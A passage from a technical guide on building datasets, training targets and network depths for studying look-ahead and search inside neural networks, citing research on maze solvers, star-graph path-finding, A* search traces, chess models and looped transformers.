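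Wilson's algorithm avoids depth-first search's bias towards long corridors, but it is slower. In the library's tests, it took about 4.5 seconds per maze on grids larger than 32×32, compared with 0.14 seconds for depth-first search. On grids up to 10×10 it took about 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most experiments of this kind.

Dead-end filling solves a loop-free maze by erasing dead ends until only the route is left. Adding loops defeats this method because it never removes a loop. A 6×6 loop-free maze has 25 walls between neighbouring cells, so opening each with probability *p* = 0.1 removes two or three on average and leaves only about 7% of mazes without loops. With loops, two routes may tie for shortest, so a fair test has to accept either. Too many openings make the maze easy again because a wrong turn soon rejoins a good route.

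*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) shows how closely a network can fit patterns in the mazes its training generator produces. The paper tests DT-Net, which applies the same layers repeatedly to an image of the maze. Earlier researchers had trained it on 50,000 loop-free mazes of 5×5 cells. Given enough repetitions, it solved every test maze of the same type up to 50×50 cells, which looks like strong evidence of a general method.

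Mazes with loops showed that DT-Net's method resembled dead-end filling, because the network left the loops in its answers, as dead-end filling does. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes.

Every training maze also started at a dead end, which was easier to miss. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 5×5 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling solves those mazes too, so DT-Net had learned a different method that gave the same results only on mazes like those it was trained on.

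The team then trained new networks on mazes with loops. Setting *p* to 0.01, which puts a loop in about 15% of 5×5 mazes, greatly improved accuracy across their test set. Higher values raised accuracy further but made the networks worse at mazes larger than those in training. The team could not identify what algorithm, if any, the networks had learned. Removing a shortcut from the data does not guarantee that the model will learn a general method instead.

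### When a model could memorize the answers

On a small enough grid, a model can do well by storing the answers. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *A007341 Number of spanning trees in n X n grid* gives the number of loop-free mazes of each size. Choosing a start and an exit for each maze multiplies the number of possible problems. The last column assumes that the generator draws every maze with equal probability.

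| Grid | Loop-free mazes | Problems, counting every start and exit | Chance that a new maze is among 1 million training mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 192 | 13,824 | Practically certain |
| 4×4 | 100,352 | About 24 million | Over 99.99% |
| 5×5 | 557,568,000 | About 330 billion | About 1 in 560 |
| 6×6 | About 33 trillion | About 41 quadrillion | About 1 in 33 million |

On a 3×3 grid, we can't tell from a high score how the model works. On a 4×4 grid, a training run of 883 million examples, as in the graph experiments above, would show the model each problem about 37 times on average. Test mazes can still be held out, but this has to be done deliberately because random generation won't keep them out of the training data. On grids of 5×5 or larger, a model trained on a few million mazes can't have seen most of the test mazes.

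Depth-first search generates some mazes more often than others, so repeats are more common than the table suggests. A large number of distinct mazes only stops a model from memorizing whole mazes. The model can still learn what to do in common local patterns, such as a corner next to the exit, and those patterns recur on grids of any size.

### Filtering for difficulty

Researchers can also generate mazes freely and throw out the easy ones. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, did this for a transformer that learned to write out five different ways of solving a maze. They generated loop-free 8×8 mazes and kept only those that met three conditions:

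- The solution contains at least 12 cells.
- Depth-first search has to back up at least once.
- Breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start in all directions, visits at least three cells that are not on the solution.

After duplicates were removed, 7.2 million mazes remained. The conditions exclude short routes and plain corridors, which suited an experiment where the five methods had to visit cells in different orders. But they do not guarantee much look-ahead. A 12-cell route with three one-cell dead ends could meet them, and *L* would be 1 at every fork.

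An experiment on internal search needs a stricter filter, which calculates *L* at each fork and selects mazes so that large values are as common as small ones. Researchers can add this filter to the maze-dataset library, which accepts custom filters. One of the library's built-in filters sets a minimum distance between the start and the exit, counted in grid steps as if there were no walls, but that doesn't stop a model from just stepping towards the exit. Mazes like the 5×5 example above, in which the exit is close to the start but the route is long, are better.

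### A checklist for the dataset

1. Shuffle the edges in every example. In graph tasks, also rename the vertices at random, because generators often number them in order and a model could use the numbers to tell which vertices come later.

2. Balance the difficulty. Measure *L* on the finished examples, give each value a similar share up to the limit of what the network can handle, and report accuracy separately for each value. If the number of branches varies, report the score that guessing would achieve as well.

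3. Look for features that never change, such as a start that is always at a dead end. Vary them, or at least test the model on examples without them.

4. Remove duplicates between the training and test sets before shuffling the edges. There are about 10^31 ways to order the 24 connections of a 5×5 loop-free maze and the two cells within each. A filter that compares the shuffled text will therefore miss almost every repeat. The maze-dataset library can remove exact copies and also mazes that are merely similar to others in the set.

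5. Hold out whole kinds of example, and more than one kind. DT-Net passed a test on larger mazes and failed when the start moved. A kind that looks easier is worth including too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' best model, trained on mazes with forks, produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of new depth-first mazes but in only 38.7% of forkless ones, where there is less to decide. Forkless mazes also have shorter descriptions, so the unfamiliar length of the input may explain part of the drop. A researcher who wants to know which change caused a failure should vary one property at a time.

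## Deciding what the model must predict

The same set of solved mazes can train a model to predict the next cell, to write out the whole route or to reproduce every step of the algorithm that found it. The choice of target affects whether training rewards looking ahead, and whether any search happens inside a forward pass or in the text the model writes.

| Training target | What a researcher can study | Main drawback |
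|---|---|---|
| Next step only | A choice made within one forward pass | One training signal per problem |
| Whole path, one token at a time | Planning before the first step, and whether later steps follow the plan | Most steps may need no look-ahead |
| Several future steps at once | Whether the model uses later steps to choose the present one | Training already rewards representing later steps, so finding them proves little |
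| Written record of a search | How a model carries out a known algorithm | The search is in the text |
| An engine's move values | Whether a network can approximate the results of a search | A program outside the network may do the comparing |
| Human moves | How the computation changes with skill | Human mistakes count as correct answers |
| Reward from play | Whether search develops without examples of it | The model may search by acting instead of planning |

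It is simplest to study internal search in a model that predicts only the next step, because the model has to make the whole decision in one forward pass. If the model is trained to predict the full path instead, much of the extra training signal from each maze can be useless for learning to plan.

### How training on whole paths can fail

Language models usually learn by predicting each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. For a problem *p* with the answer $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, training minimizes

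$$-\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

When the trained model solves a new problem, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens instead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed how this procedure can fail on the star-shaped graphs described earlier. In this small example, three arms lead out from the start, 7, and one of them ends at the goal, 1:

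```
edges    3→9  5→8  7→4  6→10  9→2  7→5  8→1  4→6  7→3
answer   7 5 8 1
```

Training turns the answer into three separate questions:

| Correct path so far | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Tracing the arm back from the goal, or following all three arms |
| 7 5 | 8 | Finding the edge that leaves 5 |
| 7 5 8 | 1 | Finding the edge that leaves 8 |

The failure then develops in stages:

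1. The model learns to look up the edge that leaves the latest node. This rule is simple and predicts every node after the first choice.
2. Once the model predicts those nodes perfectly, they produce almost no training signal. They could have taught it how the arm fits together, but the lookup has made that unnecessary.
3. Only the choice of 5 still produces errors. To get it right, the model has to chain several lookups, from 1 back to 8 and from 8 back to 5.
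4. A partly correct chain does no better than a guess, because one wrong lookup leads to an unrelated node. Training therefore can't improve the chain one link at a time. With *c* candidate operations for each of *l* links, there are $c^l$ combinations to try.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs each. All three fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with *d* arms, they found the right path about 1/*d* of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

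As with the forkless mazes, averaging accuracy over all steps would hide this failure. With five arms of four nodes each, such a model gets 80% of nodes right when it is given the correct earlier nodes, but it gets only 20% of whole paths right.

Critics of next-token prediction often argue instead that small errors accumulate as a model writes. A model with a 1% chance of error per token would get a 200-token answer entirely right only 13% of the time. A program that checks each step and backs up after a mistake might correct these errors, but it could not get a plan from the star-graph models, because they never learned which arm to choose.

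Two changes to the training supported this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the paths, so that models wrote them from goal to start, even small models solved the task. Every step of the reversed task is a lookup, so success is not evidence of look-ahead. They also tried replacing the earlier path nodes with placeholder tokens during training. Most models then could not fit even the training data, but some solved the easier graphs. In one successful run, the model learned the nodes near the goal before those near the start, as it would if it had worked backwards.

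### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Later experiments confirmed the failure but cast doubt on the explanation for it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) trained models to predict only the first node after the start. This removed the easy predictions, but the models still failed in every trial. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also found the first node hard to learn in isolation. So the failure does not depend on the easy predictions being present. The model lacks simpler problems from which it could build up the full chain.

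How the graph is written as text also matters. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the start and goal before the graph, the models solved every size tested. That arrangement leaves a new shortcut, since the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. But with four or five arms, just moving the start and goal from after the graph to before it raised the share of successful trials from 9% to 100%. When tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the vectors for the edges cannot depend on a goal that comes later. The maze format shown earlier has this drawback because its list of connections comes before the target.

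Moving the start and goal did not help when the edges were fully shuffled. An encoder-only model, in which every token can attend to every other, learned that version. With extra layers and training batches that repeated each graph with different goals, it succeeded in at least 91% of trials at every size tested, from two to five arms. Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so it fails because training does not find one.

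Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got left-to-right models to learn the fully shuffled task in several ways. All of them generated new graphs throughout training, which prevents the model from memorizing a fixed set:

- Hiding or replacing some of the earlier path nodes, so that a single lookup is no longer enough.
- Choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm, which makes some problems only one or two steps long.
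- Mixing graphs with arms of different lengths.
- Training on certain branching trees and testing on stars.

All four give the model shorter versions of the same problem. Frydenlund argues that this matters more than removing the edge-following shortcut, which remained available in some of the successful runs. The shorter versions may also explain why *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reported near-perfect accuracy on star graphs, since that team mixed path lengths and let every token attend to every other token.

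One of Frydenlund's negative results suggests that planning may not be the hard part. Some models first had to list the two ends of every arm, in order of their labels. They could name the first node of an arm but usually not the node at its other end, although following one arm involves no choice. Only 4 of 80 such trials succeeded.

This weakens Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture that next-token training will also fail on more complex tasks, such as planning a story. Complex tasks usually contain easier subproblems, which the original star graphs lack, so a failed star-graph experiment is weak evidence that a network cannot plan. Success on small stars is also weak evidence that a network will plan on large ones, because none of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to stars with more or longer arms.

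### Predicting several future steps

Another remedy is to make the model predict steps beyond the next one. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, hid a random share of each path, from none to all of it, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. The task ranged from supplying a few missing cells to producing nearly the whole route from the maze alone.

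The models had 8 million parameters and were trained on 100,000 loop-free mazes from the depth-first generator. On 10×10 mazes, the ordinary next-token model wrote the whole correct path 45% of the time, while the gap-filling model did so 100% of the time. On 30×30 mazes, the figures were 19% and 94%. The gap-filling model also needed less data, solving 10×10 mazes after training on 25,000 examples.

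The training target may not explain the whole difference. The gap-filling model used an encoder-decoder network, whose encoder reads the maze with attention in both directions, while the next-token model used a decoder that attends only to earlier tokens. Nolte and colleagues also tried next-token training with the encoder-decoder and found it worse, so the network alone does not explain the difference. They trained on the same mazes for up to 3,000 passes, and the next-token model overfitted. They did not test whether continually adding new mazes would have helped it.

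Accuracy on large mazes depended heavily on numerical precision. The gap-filling model solved only 40% of 30×30 mazes when position information was stored in 16-bit numbers, but 94% with 32-bit numbers. On a small set of training mazes, models with the 16-bit setting generally followed the right route but skipped some cells and repeated others. It is therefore worth looking at the wrong answers before concluding that a model has failed to plan.

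Gap-filling suits a study of internal look-ahead because the trained model still writes its path from left to right, so it must choose the first step before writing any later ones. Diffusion language models can avoid this because they start from a fully hidden answer and reveal it over several passes. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for such models on stars with five arms, where a next-token model guessed. Only filling in the path from the goal backwards gave the diffusion models a reliable training signal. A variant that had to predict the first token of a block from the text already filled in also guessed. If a diffusion model writes the end of the path first, its choice of first step may then be a simple lookup.

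*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Transformers trained this way solved close to 100% of star graphs at every size tested. Three methods that predicted additional tokens failed at some sizes, and in another experiment they made ordinary next-token prediction worse.

### Training on a written record of search

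A researcher can also show the model how an algorithm found the answer. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) trained transformers on records of A\* search. A\* keeps a list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken to reach it and estimated steps remaining. In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the exit if there were no walls.

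In their format, a "create" line adds a cell to the list and a "close" line marks it as explored. For the 5×5 maze used earlier, with its start at (1,3) and exit at (2,3), a record could begin like this:

```
          cell    steps so far   estimate
create    1 3     0              1
close     1 3     0              1
create    0 3     1              2
create    1 4     1              2
close     1 4     1              2
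create    0 4     2              3
close     0 3     1              2
```

The two cells next to the start both have a total of 3, and A* happens to try the dead end at (1,4) first. The next cell in that direction has a total of 5, so A* turns to (0,3). The record continues until A* reaches the exit, and the path comes after the record.

The next table compares whole-path accuracy, in per cent, after training on 100,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. Nolte and colleagues compiled the comparison and took the results for the 175-million-parameter models from Lehnert and colleagues.

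| Training target | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only, next token | 175 million | 94.9 | 53.5 | 19.3 |
| A* record, then path | 175 million | 98.5 | 90.4 | 70.2 |
| Path only, random steps hidden | 8 million | 98.5 | 95.2 | 85.5 |

These scores accept only the stored path, so some of the errors are other, equally short routes.

The search records helped a great deal, even though they made the training sequences at least ten times longer. In over 90% of test mazes, Lehnert and colleagues' record-trained models wrote thousands of tokens without an error. But the much smaller gap-filling model did even better without writing out any search steps, so a written record isn't necessary for mazes of this size.

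In Sokoban the benefit was smaller. A 45-million-parameter model found the shortest solution to 86.8% of test puzzles when trained on solutions alone and 90.8% when trained on records. Lehnert and colleagues then had the record-trained model write 32 records for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one that led to an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original, and trained the model further on the results. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of puzzles optimally, and its records were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. A 757-million-parameter model trained only on solutions reached 92.2%.

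A written record moves the search out of the hidden computation. To produce the last line above, the model only needs to find the listed cell with the lowest total. It doesn't have to trace the passage beyond (1,4) internally, because earlier lines already contain what A* found there. No single forward pass has to look more than one step ahead. Examining such a model's activations might reveal how it finds the lowest total or avoids exploring a cell twice, but is unlikely to reveal a complete search. Searchformer's shorter records could mean that some of the search has moved back into the forward pass, or that the model has learned to estimate better which cells are promising. We can't tell which from the length of the records alone.

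Search records can grow exponentially with the length of the solution, and the model has to find the relevant lines among more and more old ones. To avoid this, Futuhi and Sturtevant store the steps in an external memory and show the model only one instruction at a time. Their small models solved over 99% of problems in two puzzles that involve rearranging stacks, and the method can also run depth-first search in mazes. It leaves even less of the search inside the network, since an external program tracks the unfinished steps.

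Models can also learn to search a tree they cannot see in full by training on records of searches. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) revealed a tree one node at a time, with a noisy estimate of how promising each visited node was. Transformers trained from scratch learned to imitate several search strategies, and some evidence suggested they could also do so on deeper trees. Qwen3-8B, a general language model from 2025, did about as well as picking unexplored nodes at random, and did worse in reasoning mode. Further training on search records improved it.

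### Learning search from reward

Training on search records shows the model which search to perform, while training on reward from play gives it only a score for the outcome. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple transformer with two attention heads can learn depth-first search from this kind of reward. The model moves through a hidden tree, going down to a child or back up to the parent, and receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. After training, one head tracks which children the model has already tried, and the other detects a failed branch and triggers a step back.

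The proof depends on training in two stages. The model first trains on trees with one level below the root, where it learns to leave a failed branch and not to repeat it. It then trains on trees with two levels, where it learns to back out of a node after trying all its children. After that, it succeeds on deeper trees without further training. Yang and colleagues fixed much of the network's structure in advance to make the proof possible, so the result does not show that an ordinary transformer would learn the same method.

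In this task the model is not given the goal's location, so it cannot plan a route beforehand and has to search by moving. An agent given the whole maze or Sokoban room from the start could compare routes before its first move, which makes it better suited to studying internal search.

### Engine scores and search visits in chess

Chess engines can supply training targets that already reflect a deep search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion scores, each from up to 50 milliseconds of search. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

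The largest model reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost games while programs play on, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. Training therefore didn't favor quicker checkmates, and the model sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To help it, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among the model's top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. This help affected only positions that were already won, but the problem shows how a training target can remove the need for look-ahead.

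Part of the decision happens outside the network in the chess model that Ruoss and colleagues describe as playing without explicit search. The network receives a position and one candidate move, and predicts how good that move is. A program runs it once for every legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest score. A single forward pass therefore probably doesn't compare the available moves, though it might still compare the opponent's replies.

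A network trained to name Stockfish's best move must choose it in a single forward pass. In a test of 9-million-parameter models, a network trained this way solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained to score moves. The difference seems to come largely from the amount of training data, since each position provides only one best move but about 30 scores.

Leela's network also chooses a move in a single pass, but it learns from the results of its own search. During training, Leela plays against itself and runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move. The network's initial estimates guide the search, which then gives more visits to moves that still look good after it examines the replies. The network is trained to predict each move's share of those visits. If 600 of 800 visits went through one move, for example, the target probability for that move is 75%. A separate output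 is trained to predict the result of the game.

The network learns to predict, in one pass, the result of a search guided by an earlier version of itself. As the network improves, so does the search that produces its next targets. Training on these targets rewards internal look-ahead if the network can fit it into its layers, but it equally rewards any heuristic that gives the same answers. The targets also keep information about alternative moves. They distinguish a position where two moves each receive half the search's visits from one with a single good move, which a best-move label would not do.

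In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older, convolutional Leela network that chose moves directly was rated 2292, almost the same as their largest model at 2299. Leela's rating rose to 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move, so neither training target had produced a network that played as well without search as Leela did with it.

### Human moves and requested skill

A model of human play is trained to predict the move a person would make, even if that move is a mistake. If most players at a certain level overlook a threat, the model should predict a move that fails to address it. Some of these models take the player's rating as an input, so a researcher can vary the rating to get stronger or weaker play from the same network and see what changes inside it.

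Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with Maia-3, the human-move version of Chessformer. The experiment used a model with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman removed each head in turn, at requested ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. If $\Delta_h$ is the change after removing head *h*, and $\ell_h$ is the layer that contains it, the average layer at which heads affect the move is

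$$\frac{\sum_h \ell_h\,|\Delta_h|}{\sum_h |\Delta_h|}.$$

The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once and so win the queen. As the requested rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average increased at every 100-point step. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while some later heads became much more important. Two of these later heads accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at the highest rating, and at least one seems to follow the geometry of knight moves.

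A shift to deeper layers is poor evidence that the model is looking further ahead, although Litman notes that it resembles how human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. Quiet moves and outright blunders also came to depend on deeper layers as the rating rose, though by smaller amounts, and the blunders did so even as they became less likely. The number of moves in a puzzle's solution did not predict the size of the shift. Compared with the model's best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error.

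## Choosing depth, recurrence and size

A transformer applies the same number of layers to every maze, however hard the maze is. If a search takes ten steps and each depends on the result of the one before, an eight-layer network can't run it at one step per layer. The layers also don't share parameters, so a transformer has to learn a routine three times to use it at three depths.

Writing out the route one cell at a time doesn't help at the first fork, where the model has to choose a branch in a single pass. Depth therefore limits how far ahead the model can look, but the limit depends heavily on the method it uses.

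### How far a search can reach

Suppose a model receives a shuffled list of edges and has to trace a path back from the goal. The first layer brings together the two ends of each edge. The second can look up the edge that leads into the goal, the third can look up the edge before that, and so on. With *k* layers, the model can trace back *k* − 1 edges.

A transformer can search much further by building up a set of reachable vertices for every vertex at once. After the first layer, each vertex's vector holds the vertices one edge away. In every later layer, an attention head can pick a vertex at the border of this set and copy that vertex's set. Two sets that each cover *r* edges combine into one that covers 2*r*, so *k* layers can cover 2^(*k* − 1) edges. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports evidence that its trained models do something like this.

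The tripling that Ye and colleagues proved for their simplified transformer comes from a looser rule for choosing what to copy. A head attends to any vertex whose set overlaps with the current vertex's set. If each set reaches *r* edges, that vertex can be 2*r* edges away and its set extends *r* edges further, so the range grows to 3*r*. Their input already gives each vertex its neighbours, so the range starts at one edge and is 3^*k* after *k* layers.

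| Layers | Climbing one edge per layer | Merging reachable sets | Merging overlapping sets, neighbours given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 81 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 729 |
| 8 | 7 | 128 | 6,561 |

The six-layer model trained on balanced graphs was right 97% of the time at *L* = 20, where guessing would score about 50%. Climbing would have covered only five edges, or about ten if the model worked from both ends, so it must have used a faster method.

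The 5×5 maze from the earlier sections would be a poor test of this kind because no fork in it has an *L* above 4. Although tracing the whole 15-step route takes 16 layers by climbing and five by merging, a six-layer model could choose correctly at every fork by either method, so its accuracy wouldn't show which one it had used.

All of these ranges are upper limits. Merging is harder in a left-to-right model because an edge's vector can include information only from edges listed before it. Ye and colleagues also proved that their simplified transformer, with *k* layers and non-negative weights, always fails on some graph with a path of 3^*k* + 1 edges. Their trained models had close to the same limit even without the restriction on weights. Two-layer models were reliable up to nine edges and three-layer models up to 27. A standard two-layer transformer also stopped at nine.

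### What a network can represent and what training finds

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give computer-checked proofs about both questions, but for different networks. Their result on depth concerns a transformer that carries out depth-first search and looks ahead before each move. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, it can notice a goal up to

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

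edges away. The layers divide the work as follows:

- The first layer puts both ends of each edge into one vector.
- The second adds the vertices that each end leads to.
- Each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles the distance that these sets cover.
- The last layer checks whether any unvisited child of the current vertex can reach the goal within that distance. If so, the model moves there. If not, it takes an ordinary depth-first step.

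This gives horizons of 3, 9 and 33 edges for four, six and eight layers. With four layers it is no better than climbing, because the setup and the final decision take three of the four layers.

The construction assumes that every token can attend to every other, that the vectors get longer as the number of vertices grows, and that the input includes special position signals. Some heads also use a simpler attention function than softmax. The final check only tests whether the goal is within range, so the model may not take the shortest route. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that the longer horizon makes the search faster in the worst case.

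They set the weights of this deep network by hand and do not show that training would find them. Their proof that training works covers a two-layer model that writes out an ordinary depth-first search, without the extra look-ahead. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, started the remaining weights at small values in a particular pattern, and trained on a single graph shape with its vertices relabelled every possible way. One vertex in that graph has several dead-end children, so the training examples include entering a branch and backing out. They prove that, with enough training, the probability of a valid move approaches 100% on every graph with the same number of vertices. In their experiment with 16 vertices, the model eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

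The two proofs show that a deep transformer can represent a long look-ahead and that a shallow one can learn to write out a search under favourable conditions. Neither shows that a deep transformer will learn to look that far ahead.

### Larger graphs and larger models

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tested how graph size affects learning. The team trained eight-layer transformers on balanced graphs whose maximum size ranged from 9 to 49 vertices, with 14 runs at each size, each starting from different random parameters. A run counted as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution within 236 million examples. The share of successful runs fell as the graphs grew, and was close to zero for the largest. Even the best successful runs had a higher test loss on larger graphs.

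The network could probably represent a solution that training rarely found. Eight layers can cover 128 edges by merging, and *L* can be at most 24 because two branches have to fit into a graph with 49 vertices, so the network probably had enough layers to cover that distance.

The team then kept the graphs at 31 vertices and widened the network from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, training each of four sizes with four random seeds. The loss tended to plateau before falling further. Larger models reached the plateau sooner, but the team found no relation between model size and the amount of training needed to get past it. Left-to-right models with the position encoding common in current language models gave similar results. Models also still struggled with larger graphs when the team wrote each edge as an English sentence.

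The team takes this as a sign that larger transformers will not acquire robust search abilities through standard training, although it acknowledges that much larger models might. The evidence for a general claim about scale is weak. The largest model was tiny compared with current language models, the team varied width but not depth, and with four seeds per size it could detect only large differences in how often training succeeds. The team also kept the training method much the same throughout, and the method can matter. In Frydenlund's star-graph experiments, models learned a task they had otherwise failed when shorter problems were mixed into training.

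Ye and colleagues also got better results by removing training graphs beyond the model's range. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings had not helped. The range limit doesn't explain the failures on 49-vertex graphs, though, because every path in those graphs should have been within the range of eight layers.

### Writing out the search

A model that writes down its search has less to compute in each forward pass. In the depth-first-search variant of the graph task, the model only has to name the next vertex to visit. Three-layer models could learn this at every size tested, from 11 to 47 vertices, so the number of layers does not have to grow with the graph. Larger graphs were still harder to learn. Among models with 0.4 million to 47.2 million parameters trained on 35-vertex graphs, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more total computation.

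Another variant, called selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first picks a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, then names one such child. Four-layer models were good at picking the vertex but poor at naming the child when the graph was large. Enlarging the model from 3.2 million to 40.3 million parameters did not make the task easier to learn.

Naming the child needs no look-ahead, so it is surprising that this was the hard part. The model only has to find the edges that leave one vertex and exclude the children it has already visited. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction can do this if its vectors are wide enough, so here too the difficulty seems to lie in training. A failure on a large graph may come from trouble looking up edges, and researchers should test that separately before concluding that the model can't plan.

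### Looped transformers on mazes

A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can learn a routine once and use it at every depth. DT-Net, the image-based maze solver described earlier, is a looped network. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) compares two looped transformers on Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 30×30 mazes whose shortest routes are longer than 110 steps. The benchmark has only 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. The models mark the whole route on the grid at once.

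The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) keeps two vectors for each cell, a low-level one and a high-level one. A four-layer module updates the low-level vectors twice, then another four-layer module updates the high-level vectors once. Two of these rounds make up a segment. HRM runs 16 segments, for a total of 384 layers of computation, and reads its answer from the high-level vectors. During training, it receives a score after each segment.

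Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. It solved 85.3% of the test mazes with 7 million parameters, compared with 74.5% for HRM with 27 million. A baseline of HRM's size, which predicted the route directly, solved none. These results show that loops help when training data is scarce, but not that mazes require them. The gap-filling model from the previous section solved 94% of its 30×30 mazes without loops, after training on 100 times as many examples.

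Part of TRM's remaining error came from the training labels. Some mazes have several shortest routes, and the program that made the dataset chose among them by a fixed rule. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, point out that rotating or reflecting a solved maze can produce a route that breaks this rule. In their tests, training on rotated or reflected copies cut TRM's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they recalculated the route for every copy, TRM reached 94.5%. That figure is slightly optimistic because it averages the best checkpoints of two runs, which they picked using the test mazes. Their simpler model, which keeps only one vector per cell, reached 94.2%.

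The same problem makes it hard to interpret the gains from running TRM many times. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) added random noise to TRM's internal state and ran it 100 times on each maze. At least one run matched the stored route in 95.7% of mazes, up from 83.8% for a single run without noise. When the model had to choose one of its own answers, accuracy was 87.0%. The noise may have helped the model escape from wrong answers, but it may also have produced different shortest routes until one matched the stored route.

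Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM formed most of a maze route in its first update and changed it little afterwards, whereas on Sudoku it improved its answer over many updates. They also replaced HRM's internal vectors with those from a different maze. From step 4 onwards, swapping the low-level vectors lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Swapping the high-level vectors had little effect until the final step. The unfinished route therefore seems to be stored mainly in the low-level vectors.

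A route of more than 110 steps can appear this quickly if the network works on many parts of the maze in parallel. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed the vector of one cell and measured where other vectors changed. In TRM, 58% of the change in the high-level state stayed within one step along the route, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. By the next cycle, only 3.9% of the change was that close. So the network makes mostly local updates, and repetition spreads their effects across the maze. Dead-end filling would behave this way, but so would other methods, and neither study identifies the algorithm.

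Looped networks can also be hard to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes that predicted from HRM's vectors, with about 96% accuracy, whether its route was valid. But removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random directions. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations with a small number of active features. Removing the 50 strongest features lowered the share of valid routes by 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features.

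### Depth, size and seeds for a first experiment

A plain transformer is better for studying a single forward pass. A looped one makes sense if the researcher wants to watch a draft route change, or has few training examples. With few examples, more layers per loop may lower accuracy. On Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau got 87.4% accuracy with two layers and 79.5% with four layers and fewer loops, and attributed the drop to overfitting. These studies don't include the same comparison for mazes.

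A plain transformer's depth should depend on the look-ahead in the data. If *L* goes up to 12, six layers are a sensible start. At that depth, merging can cover 32 edges but climbing can cover only five, so high accuracy at *L* = 12 is evidence against climbing. With 13 layers, either method could cover 12 edges, so high accuracy wouldn't distinguish between them.

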